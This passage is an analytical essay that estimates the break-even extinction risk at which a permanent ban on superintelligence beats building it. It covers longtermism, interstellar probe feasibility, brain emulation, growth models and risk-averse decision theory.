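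One response is to discount distant effects because they are uncertain, even if we care equally about distant people. Barnett accused Greenblatt of ignoring this reason for a high discount rate. Greenblatt replied that a fixed yearly rate was clearly the wrong way to represent the uncertainty. At 1% a year, effects a million years away would shrink by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, so even the torture of 10³⁰ people would count for practically nothing, yet he was confident he could change the probability of such an event by at least one in 10 billion. He preferred to discount the long-term future once for uncertainty, to perhaps 10% or 1% of its original value, in which case it would still outweigh near-term effects.

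Reducing *S*, *B* and *A* by the same factor does not change the break-even risk, because the factor cancels out of the formula. Cluelessness changes the verdict only if we are more uncertain about some outcomes than others, and we probably are. If an asteroid or an AI destroys all intelligent life on Earth, we can be fairly sure that its absence will last, but we can be much less sure that a ban will last.

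Bostrom thinks stagnation is less likely to continue the longer the period we consider, because civilization will eventually either break out of it or collapse. For a longtermist, a ban that ended safely after 10,000 years would be a pause, and by Ord's estimate the delay would put only 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If a ban had a 20% chance of ending this way, *B* would be at least about 20%, and the break-even risk would be no higher than 80% with *A* at zero.

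Some critics think we cannot assign even rough probabilities to distant outcomes. If they are right, we cannot calculate a longtermist verdict for or against a ban, and a government has to base its decision on effects it can predict better, such as those on people alive today.

### How large is the future?

Other critics doubt that the future will be nearly as large as Bostrom supposes. One reason is that civilization may not last. If the chance of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect only about another 1,000 years, even after a successful launch. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of up to ten years rather than 10 million, and most of the longtermist case for a very long pause disappears.

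Bostrom gives several reasons to expect the danger to fall once a civilization is technologically mature. It would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, superintelligent advisers could help it foresee threats, and no disaster on one planet could destroy it once it had many independent colonies. Ord makes a similar point about colonies but adds that wars and harmful ideologies could still spread between them, and that a civilization's values might drift until it no longer pursued its original aims.

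These reasons for optimism apply less well to a civilization under a permanent ban, which would have no superintelligent advisers and might have no distant colonies. Suppose a successful superintelligence would let civilization last a billion years, and the 0.1% yearly danger would continue forever under the ban. The ban would then preserve only about a millionth of the value of success, and the break-even risk would be 99.9999%. This argument against the ban would fail if people could make themselves safe without superintelligence.

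The future could also be small because nobody can settle other stars, with or without superintelligence. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 10 million years, but a permanent ban would lose much less value, because the same number of people could live under it. If their lives were half as good as with superintelligence, the ban would break even at a 50% risk.

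A longtermist who is unsure which picture is right has to average over them. Bostrom's estimate for a civilization of simulated minds is at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If there is a 1% chance that this is achievable, and the alternative is 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, the average is still 10⁵⁰. If a ban would keep humanity on Earth for certain, the break-even risk would then be almost exactly 100%, because of a future the longtermist thinks will probably never happen. Risk-averse longtermists would give that future less weight. The result also assumes that only superintelligence could make it possible. If a civilization under the ban had half as good a chance of achieving it by slower means, the break-even risk would fall to about 50%.

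## Estimating how far a civilization without superintelligence could spread

*B*, the share of the value of success that a permanent ban would preserve, depends mainly on whether people under the ban could still settle distant galaxies.

So far, humanity has barely travelled beyond Earth. Voyager 1, the most distant object people have made, launched in 1977 and is now one light-day from Earth, as Gohd (2026) reports in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, and reaching it at Voyager's average speed would take about 76,000 years.

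### Propulsion and energy

Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, aimed to cut the journey to about 20 years. Lasers on Earth would push a tiny craft with a four-metre sail to 20% of the speed of light in ten minutes. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the researchers found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. The main obstacle was the cost of the lasers, which need a combined power of 100 gigawatts. At the current price of $100 per watt, they would cost $10 trillion. The price would have to fall to between 1 and 5 cents per watt.

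Starshot has been on hold since 2024. Milner had pledged $100 million, but the physicist whose ideas inspired the project said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford (2026) replies in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* that the first phase achieved its aim of looking for problems that would make the idea impossible. Both accounts suggest that reaching a star depends more on money and patience than on superhuman intelligence.

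A Starshot craft could not stop at its destination, so settlers would need a heavier, slower craft. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) assumes a speed of about 1% of the speed of light, which would get a probe to the nearest star in 420 years. If the probe delivered 500 tonnes of equipment and braked with a nuclear fission rocket, launching it would take less energy than the world now uses in four days, given the rocket and launcher efficiencies in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Nobody has built such a launcher, but a civilization with tool AI could plausibly build one within a few centuries.

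### From one star to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and put mirrors into orbit around the Sun, which supply power for more mining. If each batch of mirrors takes five years, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, leaving a swarm of mirrors that captures much of the Sun's output.

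The swarm then powers the launches. Each probe coasts to its target galaxy, brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself, which spread to the other stars there.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
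| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The plan needs the swarm because launching just one fission probe would take about a year and a half of the world's current energy use, and the plan involves launching 231 million.

For a longtermist, the speed of the probes matters far more than the launch date. Fission probes would reach only 3% as many galaxies as antimatter probes, and fusion probes 18%. Ord estimates that launching 100,000 years late would lose only 0.002% of the reachable galaxies. A ban that only slowed engineering would therefore make very little difference, but if it left people with slower probes for good, they could lose most of the cosmic endowment.

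Dust is one of the plan's physical weaknesses. Armstrong and Sandberg say that if large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond our local group of galaxies would be hard. But the dust would also stop probes designed by a superintelligence, so a ban would look better compared with building one.

Their assumptions about automation matter more here. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature, and that machines can do any task that people can do. They therefore expect AI and self-copying machines to be available "over the next few millennia", perhaps through engineered cells or modified animal brains. So their paper shows that there is enough energy and material to settle other galaxies if machines can run the whole project themselves, but it can't show that a civilization without advanced AI could do it.

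### Machines that copy themselves

In 1980, the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying probe whose copying part weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to make another probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a version weighing only 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that produces more acorns. If the copying part could not be made lighter than 500 tonnes, collecting the energy for the launches would take between 900 and 11,400 years instead of a few hours, which is still negligible on a longtermist's timescale.

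Nobody has built either kind. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Ellery that calls such probes "imminent", but that seems optimistic. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* describes a collection of machines that together can make all their own parts, which amounts to a small industrial economy. Computer chips would probably be the hardest part to make, since they now require a worldwide network of specialised suppliers. Tool AI could help engineers simplify the manufacturing, and they would very likely succeed within several thousand years.

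But people might decide not to build self-copying probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), the astronomers Sagan and Newman calculated that unchecked copying could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years. They concluded that any species clever enough to build them would see the danger. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* warns that imperfect copies might treat humans as competitors for resources. A civilization cautious enough to give up superintelligence for good might well give up self-copying probes too.

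### Working without help from Earth

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover. Engineers on Earth used Claude, which did not run on the rover, to plot a route of about 400 metres.

A reply from Earth would take more than eight years to reach a probe at the nearest star, counting from when the probe sent its request, so the probe would have to find ore, repair its machines and deal with surprises without help. Tool AI has no general autonomous agency, so it could do this only if its designers had foreseen nearly everything that might go wrong.

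The alternative is to send people. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying couples, life support and a factory would also be a self-copying probe, though it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". At 1% of the speed of light, the trip to the nearest star would take about 17 generations. If such a crew could found a colony, then human intelligence is enough to settle other stars.

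But a crew could not survive a journey to another large galaxy, which would take millions of years. The Milky Way has some 250 billion stars but is only one of the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's count. Reaching most of the cosmic endowment therefore requires machines that can work independently about as well as a human crew. Such machines would be more capable than tool AI but less capable than superintelligence.

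### Would a probe breach the ban?

A ban that covered only superintelligence would allow a machine like this. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. Its definition of AI covers any computational system that plans, learns or acts in the physical world, which includes a probe. Because the treaty also bans steps towards superintelligence, it would probably forbid developing a machine as capable as a human engineer.

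Under a similar agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), nobody could train an AI using more than 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that number. The agreement expressly allows narrow uses such as industrial automation, and an international body could raise the limits or approve some specialised training. Governments could therefore make an exception for probes.

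Inspection would be harder. Inspectors could not monitor chip clusters at another star, where a self-copying probe would be making its own chips. Settlers there could also build a superintelligence years before anyone on Earth found out. A government that wanted the ban to hold everywhere would therefore have a strong reason to forbid interstellar settlement. If it did, *B* would include only what people could achieve in the solar system.

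### Emulated and enhanced minds

A civilization without superintelligence might still gain greater intelligence through brain emulation, which would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Nobody can do this yet, but emulated people would make excellent spacecraft crews. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in theory store the brain connections of everyone in Britain, and an emulated crew could stay switched off for millions of years. A civilization with emulations might need no other advanced AI to settle distant galaxies.

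An emulated engineer running at normal speed would be no cleverer than the original, but one running a thousand times as fast would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. A million of these fast emulations working together might outperform the best humans at nearly everything, so a ban that ignored emulations would leave much of the danger in place. The treaty's definition of AI appears to include emulations, and its chip limits would restrict them too. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, as Bostrom estimated, a single emulation would need about 100 H100s, six times as many as anyone could run without monitoring. A ban could license a few slow emulations but would have to limit their speed and number.

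Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, they propose enhancing researchers to one or two steps beyond Einstein. People that intelligent might recognise their own mistakes and know whether an AI safety method would work. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, lists possible enhancement methods, including embryo selection, gene editing in adults and brain–computer interfaces. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether enhancement would work in practice, and they expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades to make AI safe.

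Under a permanent ban, researchers could not build a superintelligence, but they might still design better rockets and self-copying factories, which could be all that space settlement requires.

A ban could allow modest human enhancement, because a person slightly cleverer than Einstein is neither an AI nor able to outthink the rest of humanity. But cleverer people would also find it easier to build a forbidden AI. The blogger tsvibt (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement would probably reduce existential risk, because making people less intelligent would not reduce it and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest. The claim that lowering intelligence would not reduce risk is less convincing under a permanent ban, which is easier to enforce when fewer people are capable of breaking it.

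### Surviving long enough

Bostrom thinks human intelligence is already enough for a civilization to take over much of the accessible universe, but only if the civilization is patient, careful about existential risks, united and unopposed, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his *Superintelligence*. A world that could enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence would already have some of that unity. Patience may be harder, since Starshot stalled within a decade and a voyage at 1% of the speed of light takes centuries. Still, institutions on Earth would not have to last for millions of years, because they would have to organise only the first round of launches. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach nearly every star in two or three rounds.

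Humanity also has to survive until then. If the yearly risk of extinction is *r*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 500 years | 5,000 years | 50,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.7% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Armstrong and Sandberg allow a "few millennia" for new technology, which roughly matches the 5,000-year column. Over that time, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 makes extinction almost certain, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 makes survival very likely. Few people would notice the difference in their own lifetimes.

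Natural disasters contribute very little to the risk. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* concludes that the danger from cosmic events is tiny even over geological periods. Technology is more worrying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of engineered pandemics to estimate the yearly risk of extinction. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, imply a risk of 0.00016%, while those by experts in the field imply about 0.023%. Humanity's chance of surviving 5,000 years would be 99% at the first rate and 32% at the second. Nobody can forecast pandemics that far ahead, but the disagreement between the two groups about this danger alone could change *B* by a factor of three.

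The annual risk might also fall. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for 500 years and then drops to 1 in 100,000 because humanity has independent colonies. Humanity would then have a 58% chance of surviving 5,000 years, compared with 0.7% if the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000. A civilization under a ban would therefore have good reason to found its first colonies early, even if it could not reach other galaxies for thousands of years.

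### Reaching resources and using them well

A civilization could reach a galaxy but achieve very little of the good possible there. Bostrom's 2003 estimates imply that the same stars could support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. If simulated lives are as good as ours, a ban that ruled them out could make *B* less than a trillionth, even if people reached every available star.

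Superintelligence would not guarantee that the resources of space are used well either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists deciding who gets those resources among the challenges of a rapid transition. Aligned superintelligence could solve only some of these challenges, and events might move too fast for people to deliberate carefully. People under a ban would have much longer to decide, though they could use the time badly.

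The next table combines how far a civilization could spread, how likely it is to survive and how well it would use the galaxies it reaches. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would send out antimatter probes and that misaligned AI would leave nothing of value. People under the ban have a 61% chance of surviving until they can launch their own probes. In the last column, they use each galaxy three times as well as a civilization with superintelligence would.

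| Best craft under the ban | *B*, as a share of *S* | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if used three times as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships within the Milky Way | Under a billionth | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Fission probes | 1.7% | 98% | 95% |
| Fusion probes | 11% | 89% | 66% |
| Antimatter probes | 61% | 39% | The ban is better at any risk |

These figures also assume that people under the ban build the craft. If they had only a 50% chance of doing so, *B* would halve, and the break-even risk for fusion probes would rise from 89% to 94%. The treaties proposed so far would probably put humanity in the first row, because they restrict the autonomous machines that could travel between galaxies. A ban that allowed such machines might preserve much more of the long-term future, but it would also permit AI much closer to the kind the ban's supporters fear.

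## Adding risk aversion

Most people would refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom thinks they might refuse even if heads also gave them $10,000 or an extra year of life. With the extra year, the flip would raise their life expectancy, so people who still refuse care about more than the average outcome. Break-even risks based on averages may be too high for them.

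Several attitudes could explain the refusal. People may value an extra year less when they already have many. They may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. They may also dislike gambles whose probabilities nobody knows, though that can't explain refusing a coin flip.

### Diminishing value of extra years

Bostrom represents the falling value of extra years with a standard utility function,

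*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *x* is years of life and *γ*, the curvature, measures how quickly extra years lose value. If *γ* is 0, every year counts the same. Studies in health economics typically find that the value of a lifespan rises with its length to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which makes the power 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth 35^0.74, or 13.9, times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 1 − 1/13.9, or about 93%. With a curvature of 0.35, the highest he considers, it is 90%.

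We can test this curvature on a simpler choice. Suppose a person with 40 years left can take a pill that will either kill them at once or extend that to 80 years. At a curvature of 0.26, 80 years are worth 1.67 times as much as 40, so this person should take the pill even if it has a 40% chance of killing them. Many people would refuse at a much lower risk.

Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about 5.13 doublings. If *d* is the largest risk of death someone would accept to double their remaining life, their break-even risk for superintelligence is 1 − (1 − *d*)^5.13.

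| Largest risk accepted to double remaining life | Curvature | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 25% | 0.58 | 77% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.93 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% |

Someone who would take the pill only if the risk was 10% or less should therefore reject superintelligence at any risk above 42%. This makes Bostrom's 93% much less secure than it looks. However, people might refuse the pill because they expect to be frail in the extra years, and they might accept more risk for extra years of youth. Nobody has ever faced a choice involving centuries of extra life, so any estimate of how people would value them is an extrapolation.

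The formula also fails at a curvature of 1 or more. Immediate death then becomes infinitely bad, so no reward can justify even a tiny chance of it, but people accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road.

Bostrom also tried an exponential utility function, in which the value of a longer life approaches an upper limit. Applied to undiscounted years, his version gives a break-even risk of 85%, and it would still be 85% if people could live for a billion years. He prefers the power function because it usually fits the survey data better.

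### Wealth and longer life

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and the value of extra money falls faster than the value of extra years of life. The economist Charles Jones studied this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). In his simplest model, people can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

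Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. They gain 10% from the AI, so they should run it. As they get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

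How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of the utility function, which here applies to consumption, not years of life. A curvature of 1, called log utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, making themselves 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At a curvature of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have taken a 2% risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the risk from running it for a year would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

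This model assumes that the economy stops growing without the AI, which is too pessimistic about a ban that allows other technology. ‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’ (Houlden 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from 31% to 14%.

Jones's second model is closer to the choice about a permanent ban. People either adopt AI permanently, taking the whole risk of extinction at once, or never adopt it and have 2% growth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

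| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of death. On Jones's scale, where death is zero, a year at the present American standard of living is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, which, after discounting, halves the gain.

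This limit does not apply to longer life, because each extra year adds another 6 or 7 units. With a 1% discount rate, a life with a 1% yearly death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 66.7, which gives a break-even risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. Houlden uses this calculation to explain why the figures for longer life stay near 25% however little extra consumption is worth. The same method gave the 44% break-even risk for people alive today at a 3% discount rate.

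Jones, however, adds up years of life without any curvature. Applying Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 to the 50 and 66.7 years lowers the 25% to 19%. Longer life therefore avoids diminishing value only if people value later years as much as earlier ones.

The upper limit on the value of consumption is also open to doubt. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products can raise it. No amount of money could have bought antibiotics a thousand years ago. Superintelligence might invent things that make life better in ways no amount of today's goods could, so Jones's results for wealth alone may be too cautious.

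### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Someone can value every year of life equally and still be cautious. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of choosing between 30 QALYs for certain and a 50% chance of 100. The gamble yields 50 QALYs on average, but most people think it is reasonable to take the 30.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain that a risk-averse person on this theory thinks it is better to secure a good worst outcome than a good best one. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that improvement. A risk-averse person uses a weight below the probability, such as its square. A 50%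 chance of 100 QALYs is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, which is less than 30.

The same steps work for superintelligence. The worst outcome is immediate death, which is worth 0 years. The improvement is 1,400 years, with a probability of 1 − *p*. Building is as good as a permanent ban when

(1 − *p*)² × 1,400 = 40.

At break-even, (1 − *p*)² is 1/35, so 1 − *p* is about 0.169 and the risk *p* is about 83%. For a gamble between these two outcomes, squaring the probability has the same effect as a curvature of 0.5. A person can also have both attitudes to risk.

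| Attitude to risk | No discounting | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3%, life twice as good after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average matters | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 35% | 61% |
| Probability squared | 83% | 25% | 47% |
| Both | 73% | 19% | 38% |

These figures treat the average number of years under a ban as certain, which makes sense for a government because individual differences largely cancel out across eight billion people. But an individual also faces the ordinary risk of dying young. If people square the chance that they will be alive at each later date, life under a ban looks worse too. The 83% figure does not change, but the 25% figure rises to 37%.

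No experiment can show that squaring the probability is the right way to weight it. Cubing it would reduce the undiscounted figure to 69%. Buchak's theory permits a range of attitudes to risk, so no single break-even risk applies to everyone.

### Unknown probabilities

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two jars. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the first jar because they dislike not knowing the probability. They can't simply believe that the second jar has few red balls, since they also choose the first jar when the prize is for a black ball.

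Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes a charitable project with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. Neither estimate is reliable. On average the project saves 18 people, but many donors would prefer one that was almost sure to save 10.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is at least as uncertain. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the worst plausible probability. Suppose a presentist's best guess is 20%, but anything from 2% to 80% is plausible. Under this rule, they should compare 80% with the break-even risk. Without discounting, the break-even risk is 97%, so they would still build superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate, it is 44%, so they would choose the ban, even though their best guess is well below that.

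For people alive today, this attitude tends to favour a ban, because ordinary death rates are well known. For longtermists, it may favour building superintelligence. Depending on which spacecraft people could build, a ban might preserve 61% of the value of success or less than a billionth. A longtermist who assumed the worst about both policies would expect 20% of that value from building superintelligence and almost none from a ban.

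Research can also reduce ignorance. If researchers narrowed the plausible range to between 5% and 15%, the cautious presentist would be willing to build at a 3% discount rate. A dislike of unknown probabilities is therefore a better reason for a pause than for a permanent ban, unless nobody can learn much more without building the system.

### Outcomes worse than death

Risk aversion matters more if something worse than death could happen. The commenter on Bostrom's paper who feared permanent servitude thought many near misses in aligning AI would end that way. Another commenter replied that nobody would have an economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better. The first answered that powerful people enjoy dominance for its own sake, as kings did when they made subjects call them "Your Majesty". A third thought the outcome would depend on who was in charge and how the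 technology developed.

The economic point is a good reason to doubt that most people would be put to work, but it does not rule out cruelty by a ruler who enjoys it. The next table repeats the earlier break-even risks for such outcomes and shows how squaring the probability changes them. "Misery" again means 1,400 years as bad as a good life is good.

| Result of failure | Only the average matters | Probability squared |
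|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 97% | 83% |
| Misery in one failure out of ten, otherwise death | 88% | 62% |
| Misery in every failure | 49% | 28% |
| Misery ten times as bad in every failure | 9% | 5% |

Squaring reduces the break-even risk by 26 percentage points in the second row, compared with 14 in the first. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome, so even a small chance of misery lowers the value of the whole gamble. Bostrom's power function cannot handle these cases because it is undefined for a negative number of years.

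A pause might do little to reduce this danger. Research on controlling AI makes the system less likely to disobey its owners, but a tyrant would benefit from an obedient system too. If the chance of extreme misery stayed above 9%, or 5% for someone who squares probabilities, a presentist who accepted the last row should prefer a permanent ban to any pause. Political safeguards could change this by limiting what any person or government could do with the AI.

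A ban could also lead to tyranny. Bostrom warns that enforcing even a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. For people alive today, this would probably be less terrible than an AI-backed tyranny, because without superintelligent medicine the victims and the tyrant would die after a few decades. A longtermist also has to count everyone born later under the regime.

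### Risk-averse longtermism

Most longtermists consider extinction the main outcome to avoid. Pettigrew argues that risk-averse longtermists might have to favor it instead. He imagines four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Shorter and happy, or long and mediocre | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
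| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures contain 10 billion people for a billion years. On average, the long happy future adds 10¹⁴ happy years and the long miserable one takes away only 10¹², so survival is much better than extinction. A donation that lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about a billion happy years, compared with about 7,000 for saving 100 young children.

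Suppose we square the probabilities, as before. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, so it contributes only 10⁹. The weight on avoiding the miserable future falls from 0.9999999 to 0.9999998, which doubles the loss from misery to 2 × 10¹². The gamble now has a negative value, and extinction has a small positive value. Raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be an improvement worth about 18 million happy years.

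Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He says many readers will instead reject the longtermist's way of valuing outcomes, or the view that morality is about bringing about the best outcomes. He remains agnostic.

His result depends heavily on the long happy future being so unlikely. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of leading to that future and a 0.5% chance of leading to the long miserable one, survival would be far better than extinction even with squaring. If the chance of long misery were 1%, the chance of a long happy future would have to exceed about 14% for survival to be better, compared with 1% without risk aversion.

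Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given probability of misery with the same probability of a happy or middling future than with the same probability of extinction. A permanent ban might do this by giving up both the best futures that need superintelligence and the worst ones that it makes possible, leaving humanity with something in between. They add that trying to hasten extinction could make long misery more likely, since people would not stop having children voluntarily and the remaining methods include war and biological weapons.

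They also question why a decision-maker should be so risk-averse on other people's behalf. Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that philosophers have applied this default to decisions that mainly affect future people. Pettigrew would combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious. He imagines a lead hiker deciding whether to climb on through bad weather while roped to others, some of whom would rather turn back.

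Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would want the hiker to turn back, but they think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without consent explains this better. Giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash seems fine even if they might be risk-averse, because the ticket cannot hurt them. On this explanation, the objection to building superintelligence is that it exposes people to serious harm without their consent, and weighting probabilities cautiously adds nothing to that objection.

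Future people raise a further difficulty, because a policy may affect their attitudes to risk as well as who they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now or wait and have a different child. The first child would grow up cautious and be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. The second would grow up to love risk and be certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child is born, the parent should have made the other choice by that child's standards. People raised under a ban might similarly be more cautious than people raised after a successful launch, so a government that asked future people would not get one answer.

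A longtermist may be risk-averse for reasons of their own, and the effect then depends on how certain the ban's benefits are as well as on their average size. Suppose the ban preserves half the value of success for certain, and failed AI leaves nothing of value. Squaring the probability of success lowers the break-even risk from 50% to 1 − √0.5, or 29%. But if the ban has a 50% chance of preserving everything and a 50% chance of preserving nothing, the break-even risk stays at 50%, because squaring reduces the value of both gambles equally.

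Squaring the probability also fails to offset the most extreme numbers. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is still worth 10⁴⁸ after squaring, far more than the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth. The result would change if the value of additional lives diminished sharply. If every tenfold increase in the number of lives added the same value, futures with 10⁵² and 10¹⁶ lives would be worth 52 and 16, with extinction at zero. If a successful superintelligence had a 1% chance of leading to the larger future and otherwise led to the smaller one, success would be worth 0.01 × 52 + 0.99 × 16, or 16.36. A ban that guaranteed the smaller future would be worth 16, so the break-even risk would be only about 2%. But this approach is hard to defend if all welfare counts equally, since it makes a happy person's life less valuable merely because many other people exist elsewhere.

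Jones found that concern for the future can also raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, discounting the future very little lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the birth rate in his model is fixed and longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies a 50% risk. A longtermist who thinks resources will limit the population should not count this gain, because longer lives would then leave room for fewer people.

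### A permanent ban or a longer pause?

Risk aversion lowers the risk that people should accept, but a pause may bring the actual risk down to that level. The next table shows years of life per person, discounted at 3%, for the earlier example in which the risk of everyone dying starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Policy | Only the average matters | Probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 16.3 | 8.1 |
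| 10-year pause | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| 50-year pause | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 100-year pause | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Permanent ban | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Squaring halves the value of building now but reduces the value of a ten-year pause by only about a tenth. The best wait lengthens from 11.3 to about 17 years. A permanent ban becomes the best policy only if safety progress stops while the risk is still above 25%, compared with 44% for someone who considers only averages.

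Diminishing value has a smaller effect at Bostrom's curvature. If life is twice as good after a success, the best wait lengthens from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from about 25% to 21%. In his tables, never launching is still best only when the starting risk is 80% or more and does not fall at all.

If superintelligence would bring only wealth, the case for a permanent ban is much stronger. At a curvature of 2 or 3, on Jones's figures for 10% growth, a ban is better unless researchers can get the risk below 2% to 5%. Even many optimists about safety research might doubt that researchers could show the risk was that low. But few people want superintelligence only for the money, and halving the death rate would raise the acceptable risk to more than 25%.

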